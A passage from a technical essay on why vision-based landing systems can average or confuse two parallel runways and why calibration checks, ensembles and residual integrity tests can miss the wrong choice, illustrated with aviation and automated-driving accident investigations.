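If the score of cell 1 rises to 6, its weight becomes 0.72 and the weight of cell 5 falls to 0.27. The output moves to 2.1, which is still on neither runway. The second peak shifts the output by less than a tenth of a cell, or roughly 4 pixels, only if the scores differ by at least about 3.7.

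This is derived from the published formula, not from an experiment. Valentin and colleagues crop every image to a runway and report no test with two runways. A crop could still include a second runway. From three nautical miles away, assuming a 60° field of view, centre lines 200 m apart are about 94 pixels apart in an image 3,000 pixels wide, so both could fit into a 224-pixel window.

If the heatmaps of all four corners had equal peaks on both runways, soft-argmax would put each corner halfway between its two counterparts. If the runways are the same size and lie side by side, and the camera points along them, these midpoints are where the corners of a third runway on the grass would appear. PnP would then return a pose 100 m to the right of this imaginary runway. The paper's integrity monitor looks for corners that don't fit any single pose, so it would have no inconsistency to detect,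 because these four corners would fit one perfectly.

Engineers can sharpen the heatmap by multiplying all scores by a constant before the softmax. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) explains that too small a constant pulls the estimate towards the centre of the heatmap, because even cells with no evidence keep some weight. A large constant makes the stronger of two peaks dominate, but equal peaks keep equal weight because their scores are still equal after the multiplication.

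The loss may not correct a two-peaked heatmap either. *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection* (Yang and Yeh, 2025) gives an example in which the correct position is 2 and the heatmap has equal peaks at 0 and 4. Soft-argmax returns 2, so the squared error is zero even though neither peak is in the right place.

They also tested networks that locate points on faces, such as the corners of the mouth. Example heatmaps from a leading soft-argmax method still had two peaks after five passes through the training data, while their own loss, which doesn't use soft-argmax, found the correct peak within two passes. The soft-argmax method needed 44 passes to reach an average error of 4.5% of the distance between the eyes, and theirs needed 20. The final errors were nearly equal, at 4.02% and 3.99%. Training could eventually remove the extra peak because each facial point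 has one intended position, but when an image shows two runways and nothing indicates which one is meant, the second peak is a correct response.

### Picking one peak

The ordinary argmax returns the position of the highest score. In the runway example, it would return an offset near 0 m or near 200 m, never the midpoint. If the request is equally likely to concern either runway, the result is wrong by 200 m half the time, and it gives no sign that another peak was almost as high. Noise in a few pixels may give the wrong runway a slightly higher score.

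Argmax can also select the less probable candidate, because it compares single cells rather than each candidate's total probability. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.3, all in one cell, and another has 0.7, spread evenly over five cells. Each of those five cells has a probability of only 0.14, so argmax selects the first candidate. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Cross-Entropy Loss for Stereo Matching* (2023) avoids this by adding up the probability under each peak and choosing the peak with the largest total. Averaging within that peak alone can then keep the estimate precise without mixing the candidates, but the output is still a single answer.

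A training objective can also make a model settle on one peak. The negative log-likelihood severely penalises a model that gives almost no probability to values in the data, so a single Gaussian widens to cover both peaks. The reverse objective penalises probability where the data have none, so the Gaussian narrows onto one peak. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) compares the two objectives for systems that learn to act by copying an expert. In its example, the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A Gaussian policy that covers both peaks drives into the obstacle, while one trained with the reverse objective passes on one side.

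Either side is acceptable there because both routes avoid the obstacle. But an aircraft normally has clearance for only one of the runways, so picking a peak at random doesn't solve the problem.

### When does averaging appear in practice?

*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that learned from demonstrations by an expert that took four routes through a course. A policy that gave one action per situation mostly kept to a single route, but it sometimes hit an obstacle because it averaged several routes.

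Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found much less of a problem. On 28 common benchmarks, they compared policies trained with squared error to policies with the same network designs that draw actions from a learned distribution. The two did about equally well on most tasks and differed clearly only on those that demand high precision. When the robot instead carried out the average of 64 actions drawn from the learned distribution, the success rate fell only from 97% to 95% for pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% for a set of kitchen tasks and from 80% to 76% for hanging up a tool.

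These small losses don't show that averaging two separate modes is harmless. Pan and colleagues also examined situations that should allow several actions, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push from either side, and found that the learned actions had only one mode, so their average was a reasonable action. We therefore can't infer that a model has two modes just because the task has two solutions.

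Whether a landing system averages two runways therefore depends largely on how its training images are labelled. Averaging requires similar images with conflicting labels, which would occur if each label gave the offset from the assigned runway but the network's input did not indicate which runway was assigned. If every label instead gave the offset from the runway nearest the centre of the crop, the labels would be consistent and the network could learn that rule.

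### Why consistent labels do not fully solve the problem

Suppose engineers relabel the whole training set so that the offset always refers to the nearer runway. Let $s$ be the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the left centre line, with the other centre line at $s = 200$. The correct output is now

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s < 100, \\ s - 200 & \text{if } s > 100. \end{cases}$$

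Every picture has one correct label except at the tie, $s = 100$. But as the aircraft moves right past this point, the label jumps from almost +100 m to almost −100 m.

A standard network can't reproduce the jump. Its usual building blocks, including soft-argmax, are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the pixels causes only a small change in the output. The picture also changes gradually as the aircraft moves sideways. If the network is right at $s = 90$, where the answer is +90 m, and at $s = 110$, where it is −90 m, then by the intermediate value theorem its output must pass through every value in between. Somewhere in those 20 m, it outputs exactly 0 m, the correct value for an aircraft on a centre line, although the aircraft is about 100 m from both lines.

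More training examples near the tie can make the transition steeper and the affected band narrower. If the output changes by at most $K$ metres for each metre of movement, a network that is correct on both sides has an affected band at least $200/(K+1)$ metres wide. For $K = 10$, that is about 18 m. But when the transition is very steep, a slight change in the picture can move the estimate by many metres.

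An aircraft lined up with either runway is 100 m from the tie, so relabelling could work well on most approaches. Other rules make the label jump in other situations. Always labelling the left-hand runway avoids the jump while both runways are in view, but the label switches to the other runway when the left one leaves the picture. The square box from the earlier example has a similar problem. If its angle is always between 0° and 90°, the correct label jumps from 90° back to 0° as the box turns, although its appearance hardly changes.

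A final argmax is not continuous, so it can jump from one runway to the other without outputting the values in between. Close to the tie, however, small amounts of noise can switch its output between the two runways.

Stereo vision shows the effect in real images. A stereo network estimates disparity, which is how many pixels a point shifts between two cameras' views. Nearer points shift more. In an example from *Wasserstein Distances for Stereo Disparity Estimation* (2020), a pixel on the edge of a car has a disparity of about 10 if it belongs to the car and 0 if it belongs to the sky. An average of 5 would place the pixel at twice the car's distance, where there is nothing. According to the paper, a system that detects objects from these distances can then get the car's size and orientation wrong.

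*SMD-Nets* (2021) attributes such errors to stereo networks' tendency to interpolate continuously across object edges, where the true disparity jumps. *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024) reports that networks without an explicit soft-argmax also smear depth across these edges, so replacing soft-argmax is apparently not enough to prevent the errors. This is what one would expect if continuity is part of the cause.

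## Why can uncertainty estimates and consistency checks miss the second answer?

Landing systems that rely on a neural network often have two safeguards. The network outputs an uncertainty for each estimate, and a separate check flags measurements that are inconsistent with each other. Both can catch a blurred or misplaced runway corner. But when a system measures its position from the wrong runway, the uncertainty can be as small as usual and the measurements can be perfectly consistent.

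### Average and per-input calibration

Calibration is the match between stated and observed error rates. Suppose a model gives a range for every offset and assigns each range a 95% chance of containing the true value. If the model is calibrated, about 95% of the ranges contain the true value. Engineers repeat the comparison for other percentages and plot the observed rate against the stated one. For a perfectly calibrated model, this calibration curve is a diagonal line.

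The curve averages over the test images, so a rare but large error may not show up in it. Suppose a model outputs a standard deviation of 2 m for every offset, which is accurate for images with one runway. Suppose also that 2% of the images show two runways and that the model measures from the wrong one in half of those. Then 1% of its estimates are off by 200 m.

| | One runway in every image | Two runways in 2% of images |
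|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.35 m | 1.36 m |
| Share of 95% ranges that contain the true offset | 95% | 94% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 2 m | 20 m |

The median hardly changes, and the calibration curve never drops more than one percentage point below the diagonal. The model would therefore pass the calibration test Valentin proposes for safety-critical systems, in which the observed rate may exceed the stated rate but may not fall below it by more than a 10% tolerance. The problem does show up in the root-mean-square error.

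A gap of one percentage point matters most at the highest confidence levels. If a safety case needs a range that fails only once in 100,000 estimates, this model's range is ±8.8 m, which actually fails about once in 100. Widening the ranges slightly doesn't help, because even the 20% increase that Valentin and colleagues suggest for their network would only move a 200 m error from 100 standard deviations away to 83.

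Per-input calibration is stricter because it requires the stated rates to be right for each kind of image as well as on average. Valentin illustrates the difference with an input that is a whole number from 1 to 5, where 3 is the most common value and 1 and 5 are rare. The outcome has a mean equal to the input minus 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 for every input is almost perfectly calibrated on average. But when the input is 1, the model's 68% range contains the outcome only about 28% of the time.

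In the runway example, the 95% range contains the requested offset for only about 47.5% of the two-runway images. No single narrow range could contain it much more often. A model could be calibrated for these images, however, by giving each runway's offset a probability of one half.

To test for this, Valentin proposes grouping the test images by their semantic variables, such as the time of day, and checking the calibration of each group. He estimates that each group needs about 10,000 images for a well-calibrated model to fail fewer than 1% of the tests by chance. If two-runway images make up 2% of the data, getting 10,000 of them means collecting 500,000 images. A few dozen two-runway images would be enough to detect a model that picks the wrong runway half the time, but only if someone had thought to group those images separately.

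### How well do Gaussian errors fit runway corners?

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* tests predicted uncertainties on a large scale. It takes a trained YOLO detector and adds layers that predict a two-dimensional Gaussian around each keypoint, without changing the detector's keypoint predictions. It then uses separate images to rescale the Gaussians so that the predicted uncertainties match the observed errors.

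On everyday photographs of people, where the keypoints are joints, the Gaussian fits poorly because very large errors are more common than it predicts. For the larger version of one detector, the observed rates differ from the stated ones by 6 percentage points on average. With a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, the average difference is 0.2 points.

Some of the large errors come from ambiguity. The detectors often confuse left and right legs, which puts knees and ankles in the wrong place. The added layers tend to predict a large uncertainty for these misplaced points, and discarding the most uncertain 16–17% of keypoints removes many of them. A model can therefore learn to flag an ambiguous point if its training data contains the resulting errors.

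The results are better for runways, where the Gaussian fits well and the calibration curve stays close to the diagonal. The study uses more than a million real images from approaches to several airports, starting about 6 km from the runway and including dusk and night. It attributes these results to the simpler geometry of runways, whose corners are seldom hidden and vary less in appearance than people's joints.

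This result does not cover the choice of runway, although an image can show up to three. The evaluation pairs each detected runway with the annotated runway it matches and leaves out detections that match none well enough. If the detector finds the right-hand runway, the evaluation compares its corners with that runway's annotated corners, even if the aircraft is supposed to land on a different one. Training pairs predictions with annotations in a similar way, so the stated uncertainty also leaves out the choice of runway. If a later step passes the wrong runway's corners to PnP, the calibration score stays the same.

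*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* also reports that the uncertainties of the computed aircraft positions are less well calibrated than those of the corners. This is partly because the calculation treats the camera geometry as linear, which is a poor approximation at long range, and treats the camera's settings as exact. In fog at Charlotte Douglas airport, a condition unlike the training data, the detector failed in several frames, and the stated uncertainties did not consistently reflect these failures.

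### Ensembles and out-of-distribution detectors

Engineers commonly use two tools for cases like the fog. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and large disagreement between them suggests that their answers are unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector flags images that differ too much from the training data. Both tools mainly detect gaps in what the networks have learned, and an image with two runways doesn't necessarily expose such a gap.

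The training data may include many images of airports with parallel runways, as the million-image collection shows, so such an image is not necessarily unusual. Valentin argues that whether an image is in-distribution should not depend on how unusual it is. A picture with an eagle in one corner may be unlike anything in the training set, but a good model should still estimate the offset correctly. He calls an image in-distribution if it has a true label, the stated uncertainties are reliable, and differently trained models give similar answers.

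By this definition, an image of two runways is out-of-distribution if the request doesn't specify which one, because no single true label exists. Detecting this in practice is difficult. For the first condition, Valentin suggests training a detector to recognise whether all the necessary features are present, and testing it on images with a feature deliberately hidden. Such a detector would catch a runway with a missing corner, but an image with two complete runways would probably pass because it has every feature the detector looks for.

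The remaining check is to compare models that did equally well in training. If they give incompatible answers, Valentin concludes that either the image has no true label or the models cannot handle it, and both are good reasons to reject the image. Agreement is much weaker evidence. He gives the example of simple linear models, which agree with one another even far outside their training data because they all extend the same straight line.

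The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer when an image shows two runways. If the training images have conflicting labels and the loss is squared error, every member learns to report the same midpoint between the runways. If the labels always refer to the runway nearest the centre of the picture, every member learns to report that runway, even when the crew has clearance for the other one.

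An ensemble shows disagreement when its networks pick different runways. If five networks each picked one of two runways at random, all five would agree one time in 16. But networks trained on the same images probably share preferences, for example for the brighter runway. If each independently picked that runway 95% of the time, all five would agree 77% of the time. These probabilities are illustrative. Valentin's argument is conceptual, and he does not test ensembles on images with two runways.

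### The residual test

A different kind of safeguard checks the corners against the known shape of the runway. Valentin and colleagues adapted theirs from satellite navigation, where it is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver that picks up more signals than it needs can check whether they all agree on one position. The two spare coordinates that four runway corners provide make a similar check possible. The test has five steps:

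1. The network locates the four corners and states a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. PnP computes the pose that fits the corners best.
3. The system calculates where the runway's real corners should appear in an image taken from that pose.
4. It subtracts these positions from the detected ones to get the residuals, and divides each residual by its stated standard deviation.
5. It squares the results, adds them up and rejects the image if the sum is too large.

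If the errors follow the stated Gaussians, the sum has a known distribution, called chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom for the two spare coordinates. The probability that it exceeds a threshold $T$ by chance is $e^{-T/2}$. A threshold of 23 therefore gives about one false alarm in 100,000 images. (The printed algorithm has the final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the best fits, but the text describes the rule correctly.)

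The test depends on how well the stated standard deviations are calibrated. If they are too small, the sum grows and causes false alarms, and if they are too large, the test misses more faults. On the 1,261 validation images, the sums closely matched the theoretical distribution, so the stated uncertainties were good enough for the test.

Valentin and colleagues then tested a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They simulated it by keeping the network's normal predictions and shifting the far end's assumed real position by 184 m, which creates the same mismatch. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. No pose can fit both the near corners and far corners that are 184 m out of place, so PnP leaves large residuals.

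This is good evidence that the test catches errors that change the runway's apparent shape. But a switch to the neighbouring runway causes an error of about the same size, 200 m, without changing that shape.

### Why the wrong runway passes

The pixel at which a corner appears depends only on where the corner is relative to the camera. Let $p$ be the camera's position, $R$ its orientation, $\xi_k$ the real position of corner $k$, and $\pi$ the function that turns a relative position into a pixel. Then

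$$\mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid p, R) = \pi\big(R(\xi_k - p)\big).$$

Suppose that the neighbouring runway has the same size and heading, and that each of its corners is displaced by the same vector $t$, so that they lie at $\xi_k + t$. They appear in the image at

$$\pi\big(R(\xi_k + t - p)\big) = \pi\big(R(\xi_k - (p - t))\big) = \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid p - t, R).$$

The right-hand side is where the corners of the assigned runway would appear to a camera at $p - t$. The neighbour's corners therefore fit a pose displaced by $t$ with zero residual.

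If the aircraft is lined up with the left-hand runway, its true offset is 0 m. When the detector returns the corners of the right-hand runway, 200 m away, PnP computes an offset of −200 m, and an autopilot using this estimate would steer to the right. Detection noise adds only the usual small residuals, so the test raises an alarm no more often than it would for the correct runway, which is once in 100,000 images at the threshold above.

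Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets worse as the errors of the different corners become more correlated, and that if the errors are perfectly correlated, "perfect reprojection error can be achieved despite faulty measurements". The four corners of the wrong runway are an extreme case because one displacement determines how all four move, even though the near corners move much further across the image than the far ones.

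The derivation requires runways of the same size. A neighbour of a different length or width generally leaves a residual, but it may be too small to notice. Bruvik and colleagues simulate a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, and a camera that locates each corner with a standard deviation of one pixel. At 1 km from the runway, a neighbour 300 m shorter would raise the average sum from 2 to roughly 30, which is usually enough to exceed the threshold of 23. At 5 km, the average would be only about 3.4, so the test would nearly always accept the shorter runway.

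The test depends more on the runway's proportions than on its size. A runway 4,000 m long and 60 m wide looks exactly like one 3,000 m long and 45 m wide seen from three quarters of the distance. If the system expects the smaller runway but sees the larger one, the match passes the test even at close range. The estimated height is then three quarters of the true height, which an altimeter could reveal. A runway of the same size with a different heading also leaves no residual, because PnP can rotate the pose to fit, but the estimated heading then disagrees with the compass. If the system confuses identical parallel runways at the same elevation, the estimated height and heading are both correct, so neither instrument reveals the error.

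### Protection levels

A passed test does not prove that the pose is right, so aviation also requires a bound on the errors that the test could have missed. The alert limit is the largest error that is tolerable in a given operation. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without an alarm. For a position coordinate with true value $x$ and estimate $\hat{x}$, an alert limit $\ell$, a residual $r$ and a test threshold $\tau$ (the square root of $T$ above), it is

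$$P\big(|\hat{x} - x| > \ell \ \text{ and } \ \|r\| < \tau\big).$$

The system calculates the protection level, a bound on the error, so that the probability of a larger error without an alarm stays within a chosen maximum. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable and the crew has to rely on other instruments.

Bruvik and colleagues show how to calculate protection levels for a pose computed from runway corners. An error that looks exactly like a change of pose leaves no residual and can be arbitrarily large, so the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on the possible faults. Bruvik and colleagues therefore list hypotheses about which corners are faulty and assign a probability to each.

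For each hypothesis, they look for the worst-case undetected fault. They first find the direction in which a faulty corner shifts the pose most for a given residual. They then calculate how large a fault in that direction could be before the test became too likely to catch it. The protection level for a coordinate $j$ of the pose is

$$\mathrm{PL}_j = \left(\max_S g_{S,j}\right)\bar{\lambda} + k\,\sigma_j.$$

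Here $g_{S,j}$ is the error in the coordinate per unit of residual in the worst direction, when the corners in the set $S$ are faulty. The factor $\bar{\lambda}$ is the largest residual, in standard deviations, that the method allows for an undetected fault. The last term is a margin for ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the coordinate's standard deviation and $k$ depends on the risk budget.

With four corners, the method can guarantee coverage of only one faulty corner at a time, because the remaining corners must determine the pose, which takes at least three. Guaranteeing coverage of two faults requires at least five keypoints. The residual test still caught the misplaced far end, which involved two corners, because that error distorted the runway's shape.

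Leaving out faults in several corners is reasonable only if they are very rare. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This number is a placeholder, because neural networks have no equivalent of the historical fault records for satellites. With these assumptions, the probability of two or more faulty corners is about 6 in 100 million, far below their risk budget of 1 in 100,000, and the probability that all four fail is 10⁻¹⁶.

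A selection error breaks the assumption of independence because one mistake moves all four corners. The paper's own examples of faults include a misidentified runway edge, which would already move two. The table compares the independent model with two illustrative rates of selecting the wrong runway, neither of which comes from data:

| | Probability that all four corners are wrong | Compared with the risk budget |
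|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, 1 in 10,000 per corner | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 billion times smaller |
| Wrong runway in 1 of 10,000 images | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times larger |
| Wrong runway in 1 of 100 images | 10⁻² | 1,000 times larger |

The calculated error bound can be far smaller than the actual error. In the simulations of Bruvik and colleagues, the lateral bound, called the protection level, is about 2.5 m at 2 km from the runway when other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation. A system that had selected the neighbouring runway could report a similar bound while its position estimate was wrong by 200 m.

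Adding keypoints along the runway's edges would not help either, because they would all lie on the same wrong runway and fit the displaced pose just as well as the four corners do. They would also make the protection level smaller. In the simulations, going from 4 keypoints to 30 reduces the bound on the distance along the runway from over 400 m to below 26 m.

In principle, engineers could add a hypothesis that all the keypoints belong to the neighbouring runway. The residual test almost never detects this fault, so nearly all of the probability of selecting the wrong runway would count towards the integrity risk. Unless that probability were below 1 in 100,000, the lateral protection level would have to be at least 200 m.

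## What has happened when the wrong candidate was taken?

Human pilots sometimes line up with the wrong runway or a nearby taxiway, and investigators have reconstructed one such approach almost second by second. The reconstruction shows how the hazard arises, but not how a neural network would behave. In two fatal road crashes, automated systems made the error, though it is less clear that ambiguity caused it.

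### A taxiway mistaken for a runway

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board had clearance to land on runway 28R at San Francisco, the right-hand of two parallel runways. It lined up instead with taxiway C, further to the right, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) traces the mistake to a change in the scene that the crew did not have in mind.

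The airport had closed the left-hand runway, 28L, at 11 p.m. and switched off its lights. Normally a crew arriving at night would see two lit runways and land on the one on the right. That night the two lit strips were runway 28R and, to its right, taxiway C. The captain later said he had taken 28R for 28L and taxiway C for 28R. A network trained to report the offset from "the right-hand runway" could fail in the same way when one of the runways is unlit.

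The taxiway differed from a runway in having green centreline lights instead of white ones, flashing yellow guard lights, and no approach lights. But the waiting airliners made it look like a runway. They formed a straight line of lights, and although the taxiway is only 75 ft wide, two of them had wingspans of about 200 ft, so their wingtip lights were as far apart as the edges of the runway.

The pilots remembered seeing green lights. The captain also noticed lights across the surface ahead, probably the guard lights, and assumed they belonged to an aircraft on the runway. The NTSB attributes this to expectation bias, the tendency to interpret what one sees as what one expected, and adds that both pilots were tired. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

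A strong prior alone would not explain the mistake. Suppose the crew were 99% sure that 28L was open, and that green centreline lights are 20 times as likely on a taxiway as on a runway. By Bayes' rule, seeing the green lights would still leave an 83% probability that the strip on the right was the runway. A second, independent cue of the same strength would reduce this to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it mattered that the captain explained away the second cue.

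The most reliable cue was the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. The procedure required the first officer to tune the aircraft's receiver to it by hand, but he missed this step and the captain did not notice. No other approach in the airline's A320 database required manual tuning. A Delta crew who landed four minutes earlier had also wondered whether they were lined up with the right surface. They checked their navigation system's lateral guidance, stayed on it, and then saw the painted "28R" from about 300 ft.

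The Air Canada crew asked the tower about the lights they could see:

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:55:45 | 300 ft | Crew report lights on the runway and ask whether they may land |
| 11:55:52 | 200 ft | Controller replies that runway 28R is clear |
| 11:55:59 | 150 ft | A captain waiting on the taxiway asks by radio where the aircraft is going |
| 11:56:03 | 100 ft | Aircraft passes over the first airliner |
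| 11:56:05 | 89 ft | Crew begin to abandon the landing |
| 11:56:07 | 60 ft | Aircraft passes over the second airliner, its lowest point |
| 11:56:09 | 130 ft | Controller tells the crew to go around |

The controller answered correctly about runway 28R, but the crew were asking about the surface in front of them. The viewing angle from the tower made it hard to see whether the aircraft was approaching the runway or the taxiway, and the controller's surface-surveillance system could not predict a landing on a taxiway.

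No one was hurt. Neither pilot could say afterwards what had made him abandon the landing. The NTSB thinks it was one or more of the cues that appeared in the last six seconds, which included the radio call and the landing lights that the second airliner's crew had switched on as a warning.

The NTSB also asked Honeywell, which makes cockpit warning systems, to simulate the approach with a system that recognises an imminent taxiway landing. The warning would have sounded at 235 ft, roughly 14 seconds before the crew reacted. The NTSB recommended requiring an alert at major airports for any aircraft not aligned with a runway. Such an alert needs only the aircraft's position and a record of where the runways are.

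That alert would not go off if an aircraft lined up with the wrong one of two open runways. To catch this error, a system would also need data on which runway the crew was cleared to use, and the NTSB acknowledged in 2018 that the technology might not yet exist. The residual test would not help much either. Runways 28L and 28R are equally wide and differ in length by only 489 ft (about 150 m), and the test would nearly always miss a difference twice that large from 5 km away.

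### How often do aircraft approach the wrong surface?

Like the Air Canada flight, a Gulfstream business jet lined up with a taxiway in August 2018. It had clearance for runway 35 at Philadelphia but approached the parallel taxiway E and flew over four aircraft before it went around, according to the *Incorrect Surfaces Study* by the GAJSC, a joint safety committee of the US government and the aviation industry.

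The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in a notice to pilots that a wrong-surface landing happens about every other day. These are landings on the wrong runway, on a taxiway or at the wrong airport. NBAA (2018), the business aviation association, reports that the FAA counted 596 wrong-surface landings and approaches from fiscal year 2016 to fiscal year 2018, or one every 1.8 days up to the report's date in late August 2018. About 86% involved general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying.

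Other published counts are hard to reconcile with these. *Wrong Surface* (Beatty, 2018) cites the FAA for 330 approach and landing events in fiscal year 2016 alone, as well as 331 departures from the wrong surface. The GAJSC study counts 326 such departures at a rate of about one per week, which implies about six years of data. Beatty's figures may therefore use a broader definition or cover a longer period than he states.

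The sources agree more about the circumstances. The FAA notice says that parallel runways, including offset ones, contribute to more of these landings than any other layout. Flight Safety Australia puts their share at about 75%, a figure also from the FAA, and reports that 89% of the events happened in daylight. The error therefore doesn't require darkness or poor visibility, as one would expect if the pilots could see both runways clearly and chose the wrong one. The 89% figure doesn't show that daylight makes the error more likely, since most private flying also takes place in daylight.

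The FAA also notes that pilots go to the runway they usually use or expect, even after correctly reading back the assigned one. An automated system could likewise pick the wrong runway even when the assigned one is among its inputs.

These counts cannot replace the illustrative rates of runway-selection errors used earlier. They would have to be divided by the number of approaches on which a second surface was in view. Also, private pilots make most of the errors. A camera system might confuse runways more or less often than people do, and probably in different situations.

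### A lane that was not a lane

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car along US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot was controlling the Tesla's speed and steering, and the driver was supposed to supervise it. A triangle of pavement called a gore separated the Tesla's lane from an exit lane on the left. The gore had a white line along each side and no markings between them. It widened to 17.5 ft over 630 ft and ended at a concrete barrier.

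According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered a Tesla left into the gore 5.9 seconds before the crash. There, the system no longer detected the car in front and accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. The Tesla hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died.

Two white lines were candidates for the left edge of the Tesla's lane. The correct one, on the right side of the gore, was worn, and the one on the left side was easier to see. The gore could also pass for a lane. If it widened evenly, it was as wide as a 12 ft lane about 200 ft before the barrier. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the NTSB's findings, reports that the system lost the lane lines and then, about 3.5 seconds before impact, detected a right-hand line with high confidence. By then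 the car was near the centre of the gore and the system was tracking the lines on both sides. High confidence in the lines was justified because they were real, but the space between them was not a lane.

Even so, the NTSB did not establish why the car turned. Tesla's engineers surmised that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. Only the second explanation clearly involves choosing the wrong candidate. Low sun was also shining towards the camera, and the investigators could not determine its effect. They attributed the turn to the limitations of the vision software, so ambiguity remains only a plausible cause.

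The car's records give the ambiguity explanation some support. They show two similar turns to the left, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same place. (The records contained no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred the location from the driver's routine.) The driver also texted a friend on 19 March that Autopilot had nearly steered him into the barrier. Repeated errors at one spot suggest that something in the scene caused them, rather than random noise.

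Both times, he took over within two seconds. On the day of the crash, a game was active on his phone, and the car detected no force from his hands on the steering wheel in the last six seconds before impact. The collision-warning and automatic braking systems did not react because they were not designed to recognise a crash cushion. The cushion was still crushed from an earlier crash, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

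Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, uses both the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. That vehicle stayed in the correct lane as the Tesla turned away from it, which could have exposed the error. Four months later, the state added diagonal stripes across the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that the stripes would not have affected the software version in the car, although they might help later versions.

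Tesla had warned drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous. But drivers could switch it on wherever it detected markings, so they had to recognise the ambiguity themselves. After the crash, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the system detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

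### A pedestrian with several labels

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB findings reported by Fortune (2019). The system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times and did not predict in time that she would cross its lane. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter summary of the investigation, the labels included "car", "bicycle" and "other", and the system restarted its tracking with each new label. Without a history of her positions, it could not recognise that she was moving into the car's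 path.

The pedestrian was already partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to swerve around her. At 1.2 seconds, it identified a bicycle moving into its path, but by then it was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene, but the police found that she was watching a television programme.

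The uncertain label alone need not have been dangerous. The sensors had detected the object at a series of positions leading towards the lane, whether it was a car, a bicycle or a person. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 6 m, more than the width of a lane, between the first detection and 1.2 seconds before impact. A system that kept the positions when the label changed could have used them to estimate her speed and direction.

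The investigation therefore shows that the changing labels disrupted the prediction of her path, but not that the sensor data were ambiguous. Although someone pushing a bicycle shares features with both pedestrians and cyclists, a better classifier might have settled on one label. The NTSB also found that the designers had not made the system account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a gap in the design rather than an ambiguity in the scene.

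### The wrong vertebra

In radiotherapy near the spine, staff scan the patient on the treatment table and align the new scan with the one used to plan the treatment. Because neighbouring vertebrae look alike, an alignment that is off by one vertebra can appear to fit well. In the lower back, such an error moves the radiation by roughly 3 to 4 cm, so it may miss the tumour and damage healthy tissue. A wider scan that shows a landmark, such as the sacrum or the lowest ribs, would reveal the error.

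Luximon and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to compare the two scans and flag alignments that are off by one vertebra. Real examples are scarce, so they created errors by shifting correctly aligned scans by one vertebra in either direction, which gave them as many examples as they needed, each with a known answer. But simulated errors may be easier to detect than real ones, which are more likely to occur in patients whose scans are difficult to read.

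False alarms also matter because the error is rare. Suppose that one alignment in 10,000 is wrong, and that a detector catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct alignments. In 100,000 alignments, it would catch nine or ten errors and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Staff would have to check every alarm carefully, even though about 99% would be false.

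## What should a safety-critical system do with a two-peaked posterior?

When an alarm flags an alignment as one vertebra off, radiotherapy staff must decide whether to go ahead or check again. That decision depends on the probability of an error, the harm a wrong treatment would do, and the drawbacks of another check. Similar considerations apply to a landing, where the posterior gives the probabilities of different offsets but the aircraft can fly only one path.

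### The rule of least expected cost

Suppose the aircraft is again lined up with the right-hand runway, so its offset is 0 m if it has clearance for that runway and 200 m if it has clearance for the left one. As an illustration, let the loss be 0 for landing on the correct runway, 1,000 for landing on the wrong one, and 10 for a go-around, in which the crew abandon the approach and climb away. The loss for a go-around reflects the fuel, the delay and the risk of another approach.

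The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_m p(m \mid x)\, C(a, m),$$

where $m$ runs over the candidates and $C(a, m)$ is the cost of action $a$ if candidate $m$ is the right one. If the clearance is for the left runway with probability $q$, landing on the right-hand runway has an expected cost of $1{,}000\,q$. This is less than the 10 units for a go-around only if $q$ is below 1%.

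| Action | Expected cost at *q* = 50% | at *q* = 10% | at *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
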